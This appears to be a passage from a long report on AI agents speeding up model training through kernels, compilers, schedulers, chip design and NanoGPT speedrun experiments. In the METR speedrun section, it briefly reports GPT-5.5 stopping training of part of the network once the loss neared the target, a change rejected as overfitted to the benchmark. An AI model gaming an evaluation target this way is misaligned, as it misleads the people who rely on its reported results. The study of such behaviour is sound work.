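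One of the tasks comes from the Muon optimizer, which turns a gradient matrix into an update through five rounds of multiplication. In the example task, the matrix is 4,096 by 11,008, and the direct method does two multiplications involving the whole matrix in each round, or ten in all. The expert design does most of its calculations on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and combines several rounds before applying them to the large matrix. This reduces the large multiplications to four, with some extra work on the smaller matrices. An agent that only tuned the direct method would not find this reduction.

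Amazon found no such benefit from guidance. In one experiment, it required half of its agents to consult reference material that was optional for the other half. After about 23 hours, the final kernels from the agents required to consult it were about 2% slower on average. But the material was general, while Li and colleagues' advice described a good design for the exact task. Agents may already know most of what a general guide to kernels contains and still fail to think of the best design for a particular operation.

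People also control what happens to the finished kernels. Amazon's agents chose their own directions and wrote kernels without human help, apart from a few approved notes that people added to some prompts. People had to approve every kernel Amazon published and any change to the testing system, and they decided how much computing power each problem received. At Baidu, people approved each kernel that replaced an earlier one. MaxKernel can run unattended or stop after every step and wait for an engineer.

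Meta's engineers tell KernelEvolve which operation to speed up, which chip it will run on, and how fast it should be. The company describes the output as ready for production and doesn't mention a person approving each kernel. For the larger system that uses KernelEvolve, Meta promises human oversight at "key strategic decision points" (*Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)*, 2026).

A person may approve a kernel without having read its code. CompoundingKernel's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. The agents write them faster than people can check them, so approvers have to rely largely on the test results and a checklist review.

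## Compilers, cluster schedulers and chips

A faster kernel helps only the models that use it, while a better compiler rule can speed up every program the compiler handles. A scheduler affects a whole fleet of machines, and a chip design affects everything that runs on the chip. AI systems have improved parts of all three, but the benefit usually reaches a training run later and less directly than the benefit of a faster kernel. Google has not published a figure for how much any of this compiler, scheduler or chip work shortened Gemini's training.

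### Learned decisions inside compilers

A compiler makes many small decisions, such as which operations to fuse. Finding the best combination usually takes too long, so engineers write heuristics. Researchers began replacing some of these heuristics with machine learning years before language models could write useful code.

TVM, a compiler for neural networks from 2018, separates what a program computes from how the chip carries it out, and searches for a fast way to carry it out. Timing every candidate on a chip would be slow, so TVM trains a small model on earlier timings to predict which candidates will be fast, and times only the most promising.

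LLVM, a compiler for general software, can use a neural network to choose when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copied code, but too many copies make the program larger. The network can outperform LLVM's hand-written rule, though engineers have to build it into the compiler and can't easily tell why it made a particular choice. In *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, Klaiber (2026) points out that the learned model is a component of the compiler in all these systems.

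### Magellan

Google's Magellan has a language model write the compiler's rule as ordinary C++ code, which engineers can read and maintain like the rest of the compiler. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, describe a cycle built around AlphaEvolve:

1. Gemini writes a rule but leaves its numerical thresholds as adjustable settings.
2. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a large program and measures the program's size or speed.
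3. A conventional tuning program tries other values for the settings while the rule itself stays the same.
4. AlphaEvolve uses the best score to decide which rules to develop further.

This division of labor makes sense because Pelleriti and colleagues found that evolutionary agents spend much of their effort on numbers that a statistical search can tune. LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it applies the inlining rule, so a bad rule can't make a program's answers wrong, just as a bad tiling rule can't.

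The first goal was to make one of Google's internal search programs smaller. Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything. In a day and a half, it found a rule that made the program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. With the tuning program switched on, it passed a 5% reduction in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

The rule also reduced the size of more than ten production programs outside the search, by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google was already using. Google had trained that network about two years earlier, so a newly trained one might have done better. Magellan's rule has 143 lines, while LLVM's has 2,115, but LLVM's rule covers more than program size. Novikov and colleagues' 2026 review of AlphaEvolve mentions compiler work that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%,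 which is probably this result.

Making programs faster was much harder. Chen and colleagues used clang, LLVM's own compiler for C and C++, as the test program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck after 60 rounds with a rule that made clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard rule did. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and still hadn't beaten the standard rule after 100 rounds, which took about a week. When the researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, the search ended with a rule that made clang 0.61% faster than the standard rule did.

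In that last experiment, the newer model got its best result by building on the older model's work, which is a small example of what compounding would require. But the gain is 0.61% on one program, and Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs.

Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on register allocation, which decides which values a program keeps in the processor's few fastest storage slots. Magellan's final rule gave every value the same priority. It performed 0.15% worse than LLVM's elaborate rule, a result they count as a match.

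### Results on XLA

The LLVM results concern ordinary software, but a better rule in XLA could make training cheaper. Chen and colleagues call their XLA results preliminary, and neither measures a training run.

One task was to choose among equivalent versions of a program. For example, a compiler can save a multiplication by rewriting a×b + a×c as a×(b + c). Some rewrites rule out others, so one approach is to keep every version in a compact structure and pick the combination with the lowest estimated cost at the end. The choice is difficult because different parts of the program can share work. Magellan's rule for choosing did 7% better than hand-designed rules on estimated cost, but the chosen programs wouldn't necessarily run 7% faster.

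The other task was auto-sharding, which means automatically dividing a model's data and computation among chips. If one operation splits a matrix by rows and the next requires it split by columns, the chips have to exchange data. A good plan limits this traffic without exceeding the chips' memory. Magellan worked on problems from a 2025 contest, some of which came from real models such as Google's Gemma. It used the five public problems for the search and the 20 private ones for the final score. After a week, its score was comparable to those of the top contest entries.

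Better sharding could shorten a large training run, but the new rule's benefit is unknown until someone times a training step with it. The contest scored plans with a formula, and its organizers were still working on integration with XLA when Chen and colleagues wrote.

In an earlier experiment, AlphaEvolve edited the code that XLA had produced for a transformer, not XLA's rules. Novikov and colleagues report that the transformer's FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The task was hard because XLA had already heavily optimized the code, which is in a format meant for debugging rather than editing. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

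The model was running inference on GPUs, so this result didn't speed up training, and it applied to only one configuration of one model. A new rule inside XLA would benefit every later program it suits, but engineers would have to build an edit like this into the compiler before other models could benefit.

### Whether agents make compilers unnecessary

An agent that can improve a compiler's output might also be able to replace the compiler. Costa, Castes and colleagues tested this in *AI as a Compiler* (September 2026) using Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Triton's compiler normally translates a kernel through several intermediate forms into PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips. The researchers instead had GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly, then test, time and revise it. NVIDIA's software still turned the PTX into machine code.

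On 12 common kernels and 10 from recent papers, the model's code ran between 0.83 and 3.34 times as fast as carefully tuned Triton code. The largest speedup was for BitDelta, which stores changes to a model's weights as single bits. FlashAttention ran up to 1.37 times as fast. Simple operations such as ReLU stayed within about 1% of Triton's speed.

The results were less impressive for some of the work that dominates training. Sixteen-bit matrix multiplication matched Triton's speed on two of the three chips but ran at 0.83 times its speed on the H100. Kernels for two optimizers, Lion and Dion, ran at 1.00 and 0.97 times Triton's speed. Eight-bit multiplication, which some developers use to train large models, did better, reaching 1.61 times Triton's speed on the H100.

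Stronger models produced faster kernels. Given the same budget for 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra 1.00. Replacing Triton's compiler for this operation would have made kernels slower with any of the first three models.

One objection to using language models in place of compilers is cost. Costa and colleagues usually paid less than $1.50 in model fees for a simple kernel, and they paid roughly $5 to $12 for a matrix multiplication or convolution kernel. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Klaiber argues that a language model uses billions of operations per token to reach decisions that a purpose-built algorithm makes with very little computation. He expects models to call compilers as tools, as they now call a video encoder instead of computing the video themselves.

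A cost of $12 is negligible for a kernel that a long training run uses millions of times. The cost matters much more in everyday research, where an engineer may change a model and recompile it many times a day. Magellan avoids most of this cost because Gemini writes a rule once and the compiler then applies it to any number of programs.

Ensuring correctness is a bigger obstacle. Costa and colleagues also ran their system with Volta, a tool that tries to prove that a kernel computes the same thing as the original. When they required a proof for every kernel, matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78. Volta couldn't handle many of the newest chip instructions, so the model had to avoid them.

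After the researchers extended Volta, it could verify the unrestricted code for ten of the 12 common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. The extension increased the code that people have to trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000. Volta also ignores rounding, so it would probably have missed the rounding fault that Amazon's engineers found in one of their attention kernels.

In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) argue from their work at Stanford that agents will soon replace specialized languages for GPU programming, including their own ThunderKittens. In 2025 they used such a language to write megakernels, which combine many operations into one very large kernel, and still spent a couple of months fixing errors. In 2026 they used agents to build a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without such a language. However, the agents couldn't produce a megakernel from a single request,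 and the researchers still supplied the main ideas.

Sul and Ré also point out that every team using a shared library helps test the same code, whereas a team with custom kernels has to find its own bugs. They kept the reference programs and tests when they removed their library, and they think a field without a reliable test should keep its libraries. They add that they already knew the subject deeply, so agents may not help a beginner as much.

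Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports another inference result. The company's agents rewrote and fused the kernels in the forward pass of a small Llama model, which then produced 2,118 tokens per second on a B200, compared with 1,649 with hand-written megakernels.

TVM's developers want to keep a compiler but make it much smaller. They say that hiding the hardware's details works well for established kernels on established chips, and give Triton as their main example (Apache TVM, 2026). *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes a November post in which they argue that agents shouldn't have to reinvent basic tools for every kernel. Their new compiler, TIRx, deliberately applies no automatic optimizations based on heuristics. It gives agents a common format and checks for errors in memory access and synchronization. The developers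 think such a system may eventually do no compiling and exist mainly to analyze and verify programs.

Together AI reached a different conclusion about the common format. Its agents found faster solutions by reading source code, which took about 20% of their time, than by working through a compiler's intermediate format, which couldn't express some of the optimizations. Even so, the company built an elaborate system for timing kernels and a formula for ruling out poor ways of dividing a model among chips.

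Barber, an engineer at Meta, thinks compilers are being broken up into separate tools rather than disappearing. One of his examples is OpenAI's use of Codex to remove heuristics from Triton. Triton used to automatically merge a multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction, which changes the rounding. OpenAI removed this rule and added the merged instruction by hand to the kernels that relied on it. The compiler became more predictable, so a small edit to a kernel is less likely to change its speed or output in a large and confusing way, which helps an agent learn from each attempt.

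Both sides want to keep the tests but disagree, mainly about how much of the translation an agent should do. The experiments also leave out much of what a training compiler does. Costa and colleagues chose Triton partly because it excludes whole-model decisions, such as which operations to fuse. XLA makes those decisions for the forward and backward passes together and has to coordinate many chips. None of these experiments replaced XLA for a large training run.

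### The Borg rule

In Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, AlphaEvolve worked mainly on the problem of stranded resources. If a machine has ten free processor cores but no free memory, it can't run another job, so the cores sit idle.

Borg first finds the machines that are able to run a new job. A heuristic then gives each one a score, and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, while also weighing other goals. AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic that Google was using and arrived at this one, as Novikov and colleagues report:

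```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is then

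−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favor machines with plenty of free processors and memory. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so they favor machines where the job would use the same share of each. The table applies the rule to a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
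| 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 8 cores, 20 GB | 0.50 | 0.80 | −3.53 | 4 cores, 4 GB |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | Nothing |

The third machine would be left with 4 cores but only 4 GB, too little memory for a second job of the same kind, and the rule ranks it below the second machine. More surprisingly, the rule ranks the exact fit last, even though that choice would strand no cores or memory. Packing methods commonly fill the tightest space first, and this rule does the opposite. Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it may not suit another company's data centers.

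AlphaEvolve couldn't experiment on live data centers, so its evaluator was a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. Google then tested the resulting rule on more recent data that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, and Google deployed it across its whole fleet. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read the formula and debug it.

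The rule accounts only for processors and memory, not for the TPUs that do the arithmetic in a Gemini run or how close together they are on the network, so it shouldn't make a training step noticeably faster. The recovered capacity helps training only if Google uses some of it for supporting work such as preparing data, so we can't add the 0.7% to the 1% that the tiling rule saved.

### AlphaChip

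Google was using AI to design chips before it had AlphaEvolve. AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It places one block at a time and receives a reward at the end, which is higher if the wires are short and not too crowded. It trains on other layouts first, so it doesn't start each new one from scratch. The researchers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU.

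Other chip designers disputed how good the method was. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and found that commercial software and an older search method, simulated annealing, often did as well or better. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out information needed to check its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the method on other layouts and had used far less computing power.

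Google manufactured the chips, so AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to use, but another tool might have produced equally good ones. A published comparison of complete TPU layouts, with AlphaChip and the best commercial tools given the same time and computing power, would help show whether AlphaChip's are better. Without one, nobody outside Google can say how much faster Gemini trains because of AlphaChip.

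### The TPU circuit

Google used AlphaEvolve for an earlier stage of chip design. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software converts the description into logic gates. Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, and asked it to reduce the area and power use without changing what the circuit computes.

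Google's engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues say that the synthesis software independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would presumably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Finding the improvement earlier could still help engineers by giving them a cleaner design to work from.

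Google made a larger claim in May 2026, when Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They quote Dean, who calls one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. Dean doesn't say whether this is the 2025 circuit, which made a change the synthesis software had also found, or a newer one. If it is newer, Google hasn't yet published how much area, power or time it saves.

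### How long a gain takes to reach training

The search is often quick in the cases where Google has published a figure. The layers differ mostly in how long the later steps take.

| Layer | Length of AlphaEvolve's search | What has to happen before training benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel tiling rule | Days | Engineers adopt the rule and recompile the model |
| Compiler rule | Hours to about a week | Engineers test and release the new compiler, then recompile the model |
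| Scheduler rule | Not published | Google deploys it across the fleet and gives some of the freed capacity to training |
| Chip circuit | Not published | Engineers verify the circuit and finish the chip, then the company manufactures and installs it |

A software change can reach training within weeks or months, while a new chip often takes years to design. Google had already measured the tiling rule's 1% saving when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A year after Google first reported the TPU circuit, Dean was still describing AlphaEvolve's contribution as part of the next generation of TPUs.

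An improvement to a chip benefits every model trained on that chip for as long as it is in service, and engineers don't have to adapt the improvement to each new model. But the Gemini model that designed a circuit may be several versions old by the time the circuit helps train a new one, which limits how quickly this kind of gain could lead to further gains.

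## Optimizers, learning-rate schedules and training recipes

A new training recipe changes what the model learns, so an agent has to test it by training a model and measuring its quality. Comparing outputs with those of a reference program only works for changes that should leave the model's mathematics the same, such as a new kernel, compiler or chip. Training a frontier model takes weeks, so researchers usually try recipes on small models first, but a recipe that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Even on a small model, the final loss varies slightly between runs, and this noise can hide a real gain or look like one.

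### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the public evidence on how well agents do this work comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024 under the researcher Keller Jordan. Contestants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time, using eight H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). The contest started from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The hardware, dataset and target are fixed, but contestants may change the model's design, optimizer, settings and kernels. The contest's public repository, *modded-nanogpt*, includes a history of the records.

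The evaluation group METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas that began in the contest for 1.6 (the factors multiply). The best-known of these ideas is the Muon optimizer, which set the third record. Developers later used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models.

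Speedrun records come both from computing faster and from needing less computation. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes from 2025. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes saved about nine. Most individual records are small improvements, as the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) shows. Increasing the batch size during the run saved 2.0% of the time, and a newer version of PyTorch saved 2.4%. Adding stored information about pairs of neighboring tokens saved 5.3%, a large gain by the contest's recent standards. One record from early 2025 included a learning rate that ended at a tenth of its peak, as Microsoft AI's did, instead of at zero.

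Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

- Hiverge's agent improved the way the GPUs share work and adjusted connections that skip layers.
- Locus, from Intology, fused operations in the calculation of the loss.
- Aster sped up a kernel's use of memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and started the run on shorter texts. It also found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

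According to the times in Brunborg's list, these records cut the time by 0.5 to 1.3% each, or 3.8% together. METR rated none of the four as deep, but said they look much like recent human records. None is a self-applied gain, because the model a speedrun produces is far too small to write code.

### Telling a gain from noise

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, tested agents on another version of the contest, the optimizer track. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the parameters' starting values, and settings such as the learning-rate schedule. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, however long each step takes.

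Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, sets out how an agent has to prove a record. It trains with the new recipe eight times, and the average loss must be below 3.27859, not just below 3.28. According to Prime Intellect, a recipe that doesn't really beat 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a result that rare lies 3.09 standard errors from the mean, so we can work out the standard deviation σ of a single run:

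σ ≈ √8 × 0.00141 ÷ 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

An agent that wants to compare two recipes has to train several models with each. For a true difference d in loss to equal three standard errors, the number of runs per recipe is

n = 2(3σ/d)²

Detecting a difference of 0.002 takes about eight runs of each recipe, 0.001 takes 30, and 0.0005 takes 122. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, which is a problem in a contest where most remaining gains are small.

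Testing many candidates also makes it easier to mistake noise for improvement. If an agent tests 650 variants once each and none of them makes any difference, the luckiest will still probably appear about 0.004 better than average. The agent makes no progress by adopting that variant and continuing from it.

In July, METR (2026) reported on six agents it had tested on the original, timed speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100 GPUs available. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

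The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two models' work and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to include. Their favorite was GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which gained about 0.4% and which the model found by studying the step times in its logs. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving a larger share of the steps to the last stage of training, which uses long texts. GPT-5.5 also stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, but the maintainer rejected this as too closely fitted to that exact target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which the maintainer considered less useful for other models.

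METR also estimated that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, to find each 1% improvement, based on two leading contributors' accounts of their work on six records. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 was competitive with people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. Above those budgets, spending the money on people would bring more progress. These limits depend heavily on the human estimate. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the limit for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400. The agents also used their GPUs wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

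### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Agents have gone much further on the optimizer track. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the track for about two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

The agents had a lot of help. They could read other contestants' submissions, and Opus's best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. Opus found it only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent after it stopped working, and the restarted agent checked for new submissions. People stepped in about 100 times during the experiment, mostly to see what the agents were doing. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on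 the baseline.

For the August study, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models a total of 153 times. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs. The agents started with a recipe that took 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed, but not what it was. The best entry from the public contest took 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of that gap it closed:

share closed = (3,290 − steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

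Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). The table shows the best run for some of the models, using figures from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
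| Kimi K3 (Kimi's own agent software) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The final ranking depends partly on how long each model ran. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one, for a few hours to more than a week. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, but two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, so the lead could have been luck. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be explained by luck.

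Prime Intellect calls the 2,600-step entry the human record. But Opus held the record in May and its recipe was public, so the people who made later entries may have built on an agent's work.

Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, but the best ones differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful normalization method twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline results with three random seeds. They also went back to ideas that had failed, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one such late retest saved 31 steps.

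In 42 runs the agents discovered that training twice with the same seed gives much closer losses than training with different seeds, which the instructions had deliberately left out. Losses from the same seed still differ slightly because GPUs don't always do their calculations in the same order. An agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can therefore detect a smaller difference with the same amount of compute.

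Muon's repeated multiplications are meant to make the update about equally strong in every direction. Kimi K3 retuned them in a simulation, where the strengths went from a range of 0.68 to 1.13 with the standard settings to within 0.1% of 1 with the new ones. It then trained a model with the new settings, and the loss was 3.289, compared with 3.287 before. That difference could easily be noise, but the improvement in simulation clearly didn't bring a large gain in training.

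No run produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether the contest or the models explained it. A contest with a fixed model and a fixed target rewards patient tuning, and METR found that human researchers had also made most of the speedrun's progress, about 21× of the 31× speedup, with ideas it rated shallow or moderate.

### Contamination and missing failures

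A model may do well on the speedrun because its training data included the solutions. Every record is public, with its code and usually an explanation. METR started its agents from a recent record to reduce this risk, and believes they didn't know about the later ones. In other runs, it started from a much older record of about five minutes and found that the models had learned solutions from their training data.

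Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The models in Prime Intellect's study have different cutoff dates, so some may know more of the published work on optimizers than others. OpenAI also uses the speedrun to test its new models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it trains models on the task. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and the weaker models, because nearly all the models came up with the same ideas. It would help to repeat the study on a new task, with a different kind of model and a target for which nobody has published results.

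Prime Intellect cites a less favorable result from NanoGPT-Bench, a test by Intology, the company behind Locus. With about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and no internet access, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

The record table has a different weakness in that it lists only successes. The teams behind the four AI-credited records didn't disclose how much computing power they used, and METR doesn't know how many attempts failed first or how closely people directed the agents. A record that an agent found on its third try would look the same in the table as one that took 3,000 tries. Human records also leave out failed attempts. One contributor told METR they had spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single record.

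The studies by METR and Prime Intellect are more informative because they count the failures. We know, for instance, that Opus 4.7's 60-step lead in May took about 10,000 runs.

### From 39.9 to 6.7 seconds

On October 28, 2026, Brunborg reported cutting the speedrun time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a speedup of almost 6×. The combined speedup from all the earlier records since January 2025 was 5.4×.

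Brunborg noticed that the computer's CPUs were mostly idle during training and used them to build a large lookup table. The table covers 37 billion tokens of training text and lists which tokens have followed each short sequence, or n-gram. If the text ends in "to be or not to", for example, the table would mostly list "be". The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

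On repeated text in the validation set, including passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, hints reduce the model's loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

Because the target is an average, very low losses on some tokens leave room for higher losses on the rest. Suppose hints bring the loss down to 0.1 on a tenth of the tokens. The model then needs an average of only

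(3.28 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.63

on the other nine tenths, and it can reach that much sooner. The finished system meets the contest's target, but without the table the model itself would have learned less than the earlier record models did.

This makes the result hard to apply to large-scale training. A speedrun model trains on so little text that its training data most likely doesn't include the passages in the table. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens and can memorize much more of them, so the same table would add less new information. The table also has to be available whenever someone uses the model.

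On the other side, Brunborg cites research showing that models learn little from text they see only once or a few times, and even a very large training set contains plenty of such text. DeepSeek's Engram, which gives language models a lookup memory for short sequences of tokens, is based on a related idea, and an earlier speedrun record used ideas from Engram. Training much larger models with and without the hints would test whether the saving shrinks as models grow.

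### Whether a gain survives at larger scale

The recipes agents find on the speedrun have little practical value unless they help larger models. Fable 5's best run used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. An average training run in the May experiment took 1.4 GPU-hours. Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, so it would save about 0.24 GPU-hours per run if each step took as long as before. Someone would have to train the same tiny model about 7,000 times to save as much compute as the search used. If the recipe also cut the compute for one large run by 17%, it would save many times more than the search used.

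Eight H100 GPUs can do at most about 7×10¹⁷ operations of 16-bit arithmetic in 85.56 seconds. Microsoft AI's run took about 6.3×10²⁴, or nine million times as many.

The curve that Microsoft AI uses to measure efficiency, L = A·C^(−α) + E, shows how a gain can disappear over such a distance. Suppose a new recipe has a slightly different exponent, α′, and the same E. The efficiency gain over the old recipe is then

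gain = k × C^(α′/α − 1)

where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is just 1% smaller than α, a gain of 1.20 on the speedrun shrinks to 1.02 with nine million times the computation. If α′ is 1% larger, the gain grows to 1.41. Small runs are too noisy to reveal a 1% difference in the exponent, so researchers have to test a recipe at several sizes and look for a trend.

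Muon shows that an idea from a speedrun can also work in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by METR, found that the largest efficiency gains have come from innovations that help more as models grow. Muon may be one of these, but a change that exploits a quirk of small models or of the 3.28 loss target probably isn't. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its study would scale or that developers would use them in real training.

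Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested transfer on a modest scale with autoresearch, a program released in March 2026. A coding agent edits a single file of training code, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss improves. It then tries another edit, and can repeat the process overnight.

Karpathy used the method on nanochat, an open project for training a small chatbot from scratch. Its own speedrun measures how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of language tasks. The user chooses the model's depth, and the code works out the other settings from that. Contributors may only make changes that work at every depth.

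The agent worked for about two days on a 12-layer model and found around 20 improvements, including better settings for the optimizer and attention. Karpathy reported that all of them also improved a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That is better evidence than another record at a single size, but the larger model was still tiny. Microsoft AI's run took more than 100,000 times as much computation. Also, some of the agent's improvements fixed things that Karpathy had not tuned, and a frontier lab's recipe may leave fewer things untuned.

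### Changing the network during training

In all these experiments, the agent chooses a recipe and then waits for the run to finish. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that intervenes during training. The agent examines the network's internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, parameter-update rule or network design.

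Its most unusual changes are "code layers", small programs that the agent writes and inserts into the network. Ordinary training then continues and adjusts, among other things, how much the network relies on them. While working on nanochat, the agent developed a measurement called the phantom gradient to decide where to put these layers. It indicates where the network lacks something it needs. One code layer lets the network correct itself using its recent errors.

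The clearest gain came on CLRS-Text, a dataset of classical algorithms written out as text. A normally trained network could solve problems of the sizes it had seen in training but often failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. A short program suits this task because it applies the same rule at every size. doubleAI says code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in large amounts of data, so CLRS-Text is a favorable case compared with ordinary web text.

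In another experiment, the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent working on itself. It used a code layer that reads the model's internal state, and its accuracy on problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. This is much closer to a model improving itself than anything on the speedrun, and the network is far larger than nanochat's. But doubleAI doesn't claim that the experiment made training faster or cheaper. The code layer would count as a self-applied gain only if it went into regular use and helped train a later DeepSeek model.

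## Giving successive models the same training code to speed up

The NanoGPT speedrun starts from code that people have been tuning since 2024. Anthropic's training-code test starts from slow code, and since May 2025 one Claude model after another has worked on that same code. It trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU), with no GPU. Claude rewrites, runs and times the code repeatedly, and each version has to pass a fixed set of correctness checks. The score for one attempt is

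speedup = original training time ÷ fastest time that passed every check

and Anthropic reports the average over many attempts, about 30 per model in the most recent full round.

### The scores

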